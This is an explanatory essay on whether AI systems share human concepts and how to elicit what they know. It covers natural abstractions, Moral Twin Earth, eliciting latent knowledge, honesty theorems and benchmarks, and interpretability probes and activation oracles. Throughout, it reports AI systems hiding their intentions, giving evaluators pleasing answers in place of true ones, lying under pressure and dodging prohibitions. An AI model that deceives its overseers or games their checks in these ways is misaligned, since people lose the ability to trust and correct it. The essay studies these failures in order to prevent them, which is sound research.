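Some commenters on Wentworth's post questioned whether the counterexample describes a defect. A short paper with decisive evidence can completely change how scientists divide up the brain, so perhaps a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts. Another commenter pointed out that people with two incompatible hypotheses tend to keep a separate set of concepts for each rather than blending them. If the two agents did this, both would have the concept of a message getting through, and they would disagree only about how likely it is. That seems right for the cable, since someone who thinks it is broken still understands what it would mean for it to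 work. Keeping separate concepts would not help with a hypothesis that one agent has never thought of.

Wentworth's own repair is to choose the latent more carefully, constructing it by redrawing each part of the world at random, given the other parts. In the cable example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the message, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any particular value of the latent implies. A month after publishing the counterexample, Wentworth added a proof that this construction always gives some bound on the disagreement. He describes the bound as mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

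Neural networks have a similar problem. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that represent each input x as a vector f(x) and each possible output y as a vector g(y), and that make predictions of the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)).

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are models of this kind, with the next piece of text as the output. If two of them make exactly the same predictions and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's f is a linear transformation of the other's. But two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear transformation approximately maps one model's f to the other's. In the proof, both models cluster inputs with the same label but arrange the clusters differently. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models increasingly certain of the same labels,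 so their predictions converge while the clusters do not move. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image classifiers that performed about equally well. They also define a stricter distance, based on how log probabilities vary, and prove that models close by this measure have similar representations.

An experiment would do less to resolve this case than in the cable case, because the two models predict almost the same results. However, a nonlinear mapping does exist between the networks in the proof, so researchers who looked only for linear mappings would underestimate how much the models have in common.

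## Are value concepts harder to translate than factual ones?

A guarantee that an AI's framework encodes temperature does little for value alignment if it does not extend to concepts such as "harm" and "consent". John Wentworth discussed this in June 2024 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose diamond maximiser is the standard example of the problem. Wentworth had just published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which looks for one small difference in belief that would explain most of their other disagreements about AI. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them.

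Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably true, but he gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable.

### What fails without a translation

Wentworth's argument for that figure runs as follows:

1. People will build goal-directed AI agents so powerful that humanity has no bargaining power, except insofar as the agents are aligned with human interests.
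2. Suppose that human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into these agents' frameworks, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system.
3. Nobody can then give an agent human values. It can't follow instructions as people mean them either, because it can't represent what the words mean. Corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, fails too, unless that concept happens to be unusually easy to translate. An agent that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "human", and might replace people with something cheaper that we would not call human.
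4. The frameworks become more alien as the agents become more capable.
5. Sooner or later, an agent optimises hard enough to reach situations where the translation breaks down. A capable agent would foresee this and hide its long-term intentions until then.

Wentworth says that step 2 is oversimplified. In the more realistic version of Yudkowsky's view, a translation exists but is very long, so training would have to pick it out very precisely. This changes the conclusion from impossible to difficult. If specifying the translation takes a million bits, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a human rater supplies at most one of them. Human writing supplies far more, so the difficulty depends on how much of the translation an AI learns from text before people start rating its behaviour.

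One commenter, ozziegooen, asked how an AI could talk to people about their concepts without having those concepts. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, described an AI that simulates the whole world, including people, as quantum fields, and can therefore predict people perfectly. It could pass an exam by working out which marks would lead the grader to award full credit, without reasoning about what the questions mean. But if somebody told it to improve a company, it would need a definition of "company" in terms of quantum fields before it could plan.

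### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's make-up. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might have no such thing as effort, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He thinks a mapping between the concepts might exist even in this case. But he considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective, and he thinks most people miss this because they project the boundaries of their concepts onto the world.

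In 2022, Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Martin Randall, another commenter, pointed out the contrast but was not sure Yudkowsky had changed his mind.

It is not obvious which concepts are reflective. A commenter called kave suggested "easy to understand" and "appealing" as examples, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as counterexamples. Randall objected to "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while Randall would say they had. Wentworth argued that much of what people value is reflective, because they care about their own happiness and pain and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot's goal is to minimise blue in the world, that goal involves the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

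A concept can depend on the thinker and still be translatable. Suppose a proof takes a person an hour to follow and an AI a millisecond. The proof may be "easy" under the AI's own concept but not under the person's. The AI can still form the concept "easy for people", which is a factual concept about people. It can do the same with "appealing" or "painful". The translation becomes longer because the AI needs a model of the people concerned, and any errors in that model carry over into the concept.

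Lucius Bushnaq gave a reason to expect AI systems to have such models. Human values depend on what goes on inside people, and so does the behaviour of anything people strongly influence. An AI that predicts that behaviour efficiently should therefore represent what people are trying to achieve. Bushnaq also thinks, with less confidence, that it would represent how their values develop as they reflect, much as someone watching a younger cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will come to care about.

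One objection to this, from Towards_Keeperhood, is that people understand awe or laughter in others through built-in machinery that an AI lacks. This would make such emotions harder to learn, but Ebenezer Dukakis thought it possible in principle to learn what an alien species values without introspection. A second objection, from a commenter called xpym, is that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would model both, because people's picture of their own values affects what they do. Someone predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem likewise does better if they know the right answer.

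But xpym also doubted that there is always a right answer. People's values may not extend coherently to circumstances very unlike their own. If so, an AI could understand people completely and still find no ranking of outcomes in those circumstances to preserve. A better mapping would not fix this, because the gap would be in u, the human value function.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that two people also have different brains, so their reflective concepts must differ somewhat, yet they can usually act on each other's behalf. If the difference between people and AI is one of degree, pessimists need to say how much difference is too much, which nobody in the discussion did.

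Some commenters thought interpretability research had already settled the matter in Wentworth's favour, because components extracted from language models seemed so familiar. Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of such components in GPT-4, disagreed. One neuron in the older model GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop" actually responded to phrases like "don't stop" and ignored most uses of the word. Even 16 million components captured only enough of GPT-4 to match the performance of a model trained with about a tenth as much computing power. Another commenter noted that a match on some concepts doesn't show a match on the ones that matter for controlling an AI.

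### Having a concept and acting on it

Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought the argument over whether an AI would have human value concepts missed Yudkowsky's real worry, which is that an AI could understand human values perfectly well and not care about them. Vojta Kovarik illustrated the difference by saying he can confidently predict that his neighbour would be very happy to receive $10,000 from him, but the neighbour has no way of making him want to hand over the money.

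In the notation of the type argument, an AI that predicts people estimates u within its model of them, but its plans depend on v, the function it applies to its own states. Better predictions improve the estimate of u but do nothing to make v agree with it. For example, an AI could have a flawless concept of consent and use it only to predict who will complain.

Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning could reliably direct an AI towards any goal its builders intended. He doubted it could, even if a reasonably short mapping to that goal existed. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He hopes to learn to read an AI's internal concepts, find a good target among them and point the AI's search process at it, a plan that *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still endorses. So both men think a shared concept would not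 be enough, and they differ mainly on whether there is likely to be one.

A commenter called dxu argued that having an AI aim for whatever people would accept works best while somebody is watching. The AI can then predict a real person's reaction, using any framework. When nobody is present, there is no reaction to predict, so the AI has to rely on some internal stand-in for the person. If the AI's framework is alien, the stand-in may have matched people's judgements in training and still differ from them elsewhere.

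Dukakis replied that training a model to predict a philosopher's writing gives it constant practice at inferring the philosopher's opinions, so it should be good at this. Developers can also test it on judgements they held back from training. That seems right for any case a person has judged, but held-back data can't cover cases too complicated for anyone to judge.

### Moral Twin Earth

Suppose an AI has one concept that covers exactly the things people call good, and a different concept that determines what it does. Either could seem to be the AI's version of "good", the first because it applies to the same things as the human concept and the second because it plays the same role in guiding action. Philosophers have studied a similar puzzle about human communities.

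Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Most philosophers agree that the word "water" refers to a different substance there, so a visitor from Twin Earth who says "water isn't H₂O" is not contradicting us. Richard Boyd later proposed that moral words work similarly, with "good" referring to whatever property causally regulates how people use the word.

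Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment to refute Boyd's theory that a moral word refers to the property that regulates its use. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes it, "good" plays the same role in both communities, guiding deliberation and feelings such as resentment. On Earth, a property like maximising happiness regulates the word. On Moral Twin Earth, the regulating property is being something one could will as a universal law. Suppose that pushing one man off a bridge would save five others. People on Earth call this good, and people on Moral Twin Earth deny it. If Boyd's theory is right, the two communities are talking about different properties and don't really disagree, but Horgan and Timmons think they plainly do.

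Philosophers still dispute the Moral Twin Earth argument. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, argues that it fails. Jorn Sonderholm tried to show that the intuition behind it is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* offers an Aristotelian reply. On this view, "good" always means good as a member of some kind, and a morally good person is good as a human being. An AI's standard for a good AI would then not conflict with our standard for a good human being, because the two standards apply to different kinds.

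The example assumes that two communities can use "good" in the same way to decide what to do and still choose opposite actions. For alignment, that assumption matters more than the dispute about meaning, because what happens to the man on the bridge depends on the action chosen, whether the communities disagree or merely talk past each other.

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks whether a community could have a concept that settles what to do, exactly as "ought" does for us, but applies to different actions. If a concept's role in settling what to do fixes what it refers to, the answer is no, and a community that seemed to have such a concept would just be wrong about what people ought to do. If the role leaves the reference open, another community could have a rival concept, "ought*". We could say that everyone ought to use our concept, but they could reply that everyone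 ought* to use theirs, and it is hard even to state the question of which to use without relying on one of them.

Both possibilities cause trouble for someone who translates "good" by its role. Imagine a hospital AI that plans to maximise the number of operations but has an accurate concept of what patients and doctors call good treatment. Translating by role would turn the AI's term for "many operations" into "good". The staff would hear that the AI always aims for good treatment, which would be true by that dictionary, while it operated on everybody. If role does fix reference, the staff could add that the AI is mistaken about goodness, but that would not stop the operations.

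Translating by extension picks out the right concept in this example, but the AI doesn't plan with that concept, so somebody still has to connect it to the AI's planning. Deciding which extension to copy is also difficult. An AI that learned "good treatment" from hospitals that rarely asked for consent would leave consent out. People who later insisted on consent would say that the hospitals had been wrong, not that the term had changed its meaning. A translation by extension therefore has to include the corrections people would make, which depend on how they reason as well as on what they currently call good.

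### How exact does a value concept have to be?

If nobody can translate human values perfectly, the size of the remaining error matters. Joe Carlsmith examines this in a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "human-like" motivations, he means motivations built from human concepts, whether or not any human has those motivations. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have human-like motivations in this sense if its concept of a paperclip matched ours.

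Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI optimising hard enough for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world. He also thinks it plausible that current training methods produce alien motivations, although AI systems learn concepts like honesty from human text early in their development. This is an advantage over evolution, which could not direct early humans' motives at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it.

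But he denies that safety requires getting long-term goals exactly right. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks this approach tolerates more error. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if that difference causes a catastrophe in a situation it actually meets. Two people also have slightly different concepts of honesty, and we don't conclude that one of them will lie whenever something unusual happens.

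Carlsmith suggests that concepts like honesty can tolerate more inaccuracy because they work more like classifiers than targets. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less accurate concept of "cat" than producing the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, without searching for the most honest action.

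A small calculation supports the distinction. Suppose an AI's value concept is right about all but one in 10,000 options, and the exceptions are worthless options that it rates above everything else. If the AI considers a single option, the chance that it is one of the exceptions is 0.01%. If it searches n options and takes the one it rates highest, the chance of choosing an exception is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ,

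assuming the errors are independent. This is about 1% for 100 options, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000. The concept is equally accurate in every case, but a harder search is more likely to find its mistakes.

The same calculation shows a weakness in Carlsmith's proposal. Suppose a prohibition fails to cover one in 10,000 of the harmful ways to make money. An AI that never looks for a way around the prohibition will rarely come across one. But if the AI is trying hard to make money, and the harmful methods pay better, it may examine 100,000 of them and will almost certainly find one that the prohibition doesn't cover. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. He also notes that a prohibition could fail when the AI's framework changes.

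His answer relies partly on keeping n small by limiting the harmful options available to the AI. He also argues that a wrong concept of honesty would not by itself give an AI a reason to seek power, as a wrong long-term goal would. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show that alien motivations would generalise imperfectly, but not that the failures would be catastrophic in the situations that matter. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle where the burden of proof lies, because an argument that catastrophe doesn't follow falls well short of evidence that a particular system is safe.

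Carlsmith is most hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, which people could still restrict and test. He wants their help finding a better way to build anything smarter, because he thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with strange motives to choose not to take control.

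## Can an AI be trained to answer questions in human terms?

The most direct way to get a mapping is to train the AI to answer questions in ordinary language. If a hospital AI could reliably say whether a patient wanted an operation, the staff would not need to understand the framework behind the answer. Its answers would serve as τ, the mapping from the AI's states to human descriptions. But people can reward only answers that seem right to them, and an AI could learn to give those answers whether or not they are true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check.

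### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI that runs the vault contains a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI searches for plans whose footage they would approve. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of them, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still on its pedestal, so the footage looks perfect.

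To predict that footage, the predictor has to take the screen into account somehow, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond has gone. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't check its answers about plans they don't understand, so the researchers train it on easier cases, such as ones where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will still answer correctly when the plans get harder.

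At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's description of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and looks up which of these places they fall in.
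- A human simulator uses only the plan and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) compares two worlds that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

In the notation of the type argument, let o(a) be the footage the AI predicts in state a, and let β(o) be the description a person would give after watching footage o. The translator answers from τ(a) and the simulator from β(o(a)). They agree whenever the footage doesn't fool people. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

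### Why simulation can be simpler

Training often favours simpler solutions, and the translator might seem simpler than the simulator. It only has to find each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator needs a complete model of how people interpret what they see. If the human and AI frameworks were identical, τ would be trivial.

But the length of β depends only on the people, whereas the length of τ depends on how far the AI's framework is from theirs. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to output the number of people in a room. This is easy if the predictor represents solid objects but harder if it represents molecules, atoms or fields, because each further layer makes the translation longer. Suppose that β takes 10 million bits to specify, and that τ takes 1 million for a solid-object predictor but 50 million for a field predictor. A preference for short descriptions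 would select the translator for the solid-object predictor and the simulator for the field predictor. A mismatch between frameworks can therefore change which reporter training produces, even if τ exists and nobody makes a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that an AI will think purely in terms of fundamental physics. They worry more about messy mismatches between its concepts and human ones, and note that large language models already do some of their work in ways researchers can't interpret. It may become unclear whether such a model uses words to explain its own view or to predict what a person would say. Learning from human writing probably makes both kinds of reporter simpler, because it gives a model many human concepts and a lot of practice at predicting people. It is hard to guess which kind benefits more.

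Better training data might help the reporter. For example, someone could operate the vault by hand and try to fool other people who watch the footage. If the camera has a hundred weaknesses and the observers check only three, the operator might exploit one of the others. The operator knows what happened and can label the case correctly, so a reporter that imitates those observers will give an answer that doesn't match the label. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will answer correctly, and it would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but this might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, but that model might have no variable for "diamond", and then they could use it to label only the footage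 itself.

Other proposals penalise the simulator for how it works. A limit on computation time might favour the translator, which can reuse results that the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues think this could fail if a simulated person can easily work out the training cases, but they consider it more promising than their other ideas. They also consider penalising a reporter that relies on results the predictor computes late. The predictor usually computes that the thief takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so the penalty would usually fall on a reporter that relies on the footage. But a careful thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. Once the thief controls the camera, the simulator can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided, so it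 can answer earlier than the translator.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a coherent case in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often training would produce a simulator in practice. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that the AI's model and the human one both reflect an underlying reality, and that some mapping between them exists.

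### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically and prove limits on what training can achieve. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Each diagram contains chance variables, the agent's decisions and a utility, which is the reward the agent is trained to maximise. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

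One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three, so arrows run from sunshine, Y, to each measurement. But nobody has recorded the sunshine, so no arrow runs from Y to the agent's answer, D, or to the reward, U. The agent may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but the developers can't directly reward it for being right.

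Friedl and colleagues define two standards for an answer y to a question about Y. The answer is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more likely, given what it has observed:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ,

where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a call that is honest but untrue. Under some technical conditions, though, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Developers who can't see an agent's beliefs could then reward honesty by rewarding truth, provided they know the truth.

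Often they don't. Let E be the evaluator's best guess at the right answer, so that the agent earns 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, and the human simulator is one example. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about it:

- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. "Fully capable" means that the agent earns the highest expected reward in every situation that training covers. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best prediction of the evaluator's answer differs from the best guess at the truth that its observations allow.
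- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator. A strategy is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of the agents that do best in training.

### The code checker

To illustrate the problem, Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns to predict whether code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, but the AI is later given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect. Some made-up numbers show how both theorems apply.

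Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and gets every one right. A truthful AI that reports whether the code works and a simulator that predicts the engineer's label both score 1,000. Then 100 new programs arrive, 20 of which have flaws that the engineer would miss. The truthful AI judges all 100 correctly, while the simulator approves those 20. If the engineer graded these answers, the simulator would score 100 and the truthful AI 80. The proof of the theorem about error-free training has the same structure, with the simulator as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

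Now suppose that the engineer always overlooks one recognisable kind of bug, which occurs in 10 of the 1,000 training programs. The simulator still scores 1,000 but the truthful AI scores 990, so the AI that repeats the engineer's error gets the best score. Random errors would not have this effect, because the AI could not predict which 10 programs the engineer had mislabelled, and its best guess at each label would still be the truth.

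Neither theorem is as bleak as the paper's title. Real training seldom produces an agent that earns every possible reward, and the truthful AI here misses only 1% of them, so training might still produce it despite a few learnable mistakes. The theorem about error-free training is nearly true by definition, since an indifferent strategy is one that could produce any of the best-scoring agents, and a simulator is among them. Honesty is then not guaranteed, but it could still be likely. Developers who want a guarantee need some reason why training would produce an honest agent rather than a simulator that behaves identically.

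### What the theorems leave out

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share all the same variables, so their examples contain no conceptual gap. The code checker has the engineer's concept of correct code but may still learn to predict what the engineer would say. Even an AI that shared every human concept could therefore fail to give honest answers.

A conceptual gap creates a problem for the definition of honesty, because the AI may assign no probabilities to Y. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in that case, and leave the question to future work. One could use τ to translate the AI's states into human descriptions and pick the most probable one. But honesty would then presuppose the mapping that honest answers were supposed to provide.

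This definition could also allow useless answers. The hospital AI that can tell only whether an operation took place would assign a probability of 1/2 to the patient having wanted it, so "yes" and "no" would both count as honest.

The impossibility result also covers only training strategies that depend on how the agent behaves. It does not cover a penalty on complexity or computation time, which can favour one of two agents that behave identically, although it may favour the wrong one. Developers can also reward an agent according to its internal states. For example, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector reduced deception under certain conditions, including that the detector caught a high proportion of lies.

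Developers can also train on more kinds of question when they can observe more of the truth. For example, astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846. After that, they could have checked an answer about its position directly. But Friedl and colleagues think developers will probably never be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

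### Do honest answers carry over to harder questions?

Researchers can't check a reporter's answers to questions that nobody can answer, so they can instead withhold some answers they do have from training and use them to test it. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes an experiment in which bilingual speakers would give a model feedback only on its answers about syntax and definitions, then check whether its answers about tone were honest.

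Models from early 2025 and before did not seem to become more honest just by becoming more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) put models under pressure to lie and separately tested whether their beliefs were accurate. Highly capable models tended to get more than 70% of the facts right, but none was explicitly honest under pressure in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

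Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether a probe trained on easy questions also works on hard ones. They trained the probe on a model's activations for statements about which of two things is larger, then used it to judge harder material, such as solutions to maths word problems. They also tried methods that need no correct labels, including one that looks for a direction in the activations along which contradictory statements are classified in opposite ways.

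One of their tests comes close to distinguishing a translator from a simulator. Each maths problem had a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, which the researchers picked at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution changed most results by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The methods were partly detecting what somebody believed instead of what was true. They did worse still on political statements, where almost all of them followed a statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy.

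The easy training worked better for detecting malicious computer commands. With the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, the probe had an 87% chance of ranking a randomly chosen safe sequence of commands above a randomly chosen malicious one. With the smaller model, the chance was 67%, although another method reached 75% when half of its training examples were malicious.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political value judgements, on which a good method should be unsure. The methods were about as confident about the politics as about the maths. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

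None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested was reliable. They tested only prompts and probes, on models from 2024, and did not retrain the models. A trained reporter might do better, but its developers would have trouble telling whether it did. These methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, and a failure there could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) found little sign that training a model on false answers makes it dishonest in general. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to argue for the gender of the person who wrote each of 400 blog posts, and it settled on the wrong gender 29% of the time. They then trained the model on either its correct answers or its false ones and tested it on unrelated subjects, such as topics that China censors. Both kinds of training usually had almost the same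 effect.

In a stricter version, Africa and Pfau used 34 persuasive but false answers. A probe could still recover the author's true gender in 74% of these cases, which suggests that the model often had the right information. Training on the false answers pushed the model somewhat towards the Chinese government's account of censored topics, but did not make it lie more under pressure. This is reassuring about false labels, but training on true answers usually had no advantage over training on false ones, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that true answers to easy questions will make a model honest elsewhere.

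Attempts to train honesty more directly have also had mixed results. Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied a method in which a model answers factual questions, lying half the time, and learns to admit whether it lied. Earlier work had found this useful for uncovering hidden behaviour, but the model also made more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained models to detect other models' lies. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, these detectors barely beat models that had only received instructions, and larger models with instructions often did better than the detectors.

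Such experiments are hard to interpret without independent evidence of what a model believes. If training convinces a model that the sky is green, the model isn't lying when it says so. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of models that developers had trained to behave deceptively. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models believed anything different from what they said. They therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify.

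### Describing a better evaluator

If training tends to produce a simulator, developers could try to choose whom it simulates. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training example, then tell the trained model that a better evaluator will judge its answers. If that evaluator never made mistakes, a model that correctly predicted the evaluator's verdicts would be telling the truth.

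Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles from four political perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labeled with its perspective. They then gave the model the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. On 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, it scored 64.8% for even-handedness. Models trained on the same articles scored 49.8% when the articles had no labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, scored 82.0%, so the method reversed a little under half of the drop. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

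Their other experiment used simple addition. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit problem was correct, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user was wrong, the basic reward was 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, with s between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. Harris and colleagues then told the model that the evaluator's suggestibility was zero. It wrongly agreed at a rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and kept the original model's habit of agreeing in the other three.

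The reward formula suggests why the labels helped. If s was spread evenly over its range, a model without labels would receive an average reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer, the same as for correcting one, so training would do little to change its behavior. A model with labels could learn that correcting the user earned a higher reward whenever s was below 1, which was true in about half of its training. The zero label was outside the training range, but training had already rewarded the right response to it, which was to correct the user.

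Neither experiment involved questions too hard for people to check. In the vault example, a reporter given the description "an evaluator nobody can fool" might say where the diamond really is. Or it might say what an exceptionally careful person would conclude from the footage, in which case a thief who had planned to fool such a person would still get away with the diamond.

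## Can a mapping be learned from the AI's internal states?

Training that uses only an AI's answers cannot distinguish a translator from a simulator that gives the same answers. But engineers can also see the activations inside a language model, and several groups have tried to learn directly from these activations what the model represents. Their methods differ mainly in how much people must specify in advance about what the activations mean.

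### Probes

Probes, the small programs that detect a chosen property from a model's activations, need the most human labelling. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe never sees the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

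Researchers have used probes and similar tools to recover grammatical features, and the board state in the game Othello, from models' internal states. For the hospital AI, someone could collect cases where the staff know the patient's wishes and train a probe to detect them. But if nearly all the willing patients in the examples had signed a consent form, the probe might learn to detect the form instead. As with the mouse and the cheese, fixing this would take correctly labelled cases in which willing patients had not signed or unwilling patients had. A probe can also recover information that the model encodes but never uses. Each additional concept also needs its own labels.

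### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, so one oracle can do the work of many probes. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by giving a copy of the model under study some extra training. The oracle receives a question along with some placeholder words. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation v from the model under study, rescale it to the length of the oracle's own activation h, and add the two:

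h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the model's hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations, which requires no labels because the text contains the answer.

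Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. When a model was following a coded instruction that it would not reveal, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%. The researchers also taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name. It got about 14% of the facts right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

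These tests are hard, and the oracles were trained only on the original models, not on the versions with secrets. Their results are some evidence that a learned mapping can still work after a little further training, as the stability test requires. But an oracle that names the wrong word four times out of five is more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for making decisions.

The oracle also guesses when it has little information, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by ten points. One oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did.

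The successes are also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can score well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. Such an oracle would closely resemble the human simulator. If it read the vault AI's activations, worked out what the camera would show and judged by that, it would report that the diamond was safe. The secret words and fictional people are useful tests because the answers are not in the text, but much of the training rewards reconstructing the text.

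### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method trains two models, both starting as copies of the model under study, and does not need questions with known answers. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text of up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The reconstructor receives only this text and produces ĥ, an estimate of h. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. Nobody can check directly whether the text is accurate, so Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents the reconstructor as a way to judge the verbaliser.

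The method still requires human language. Both models first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. Without this training, the verbaliser produced nonsense.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

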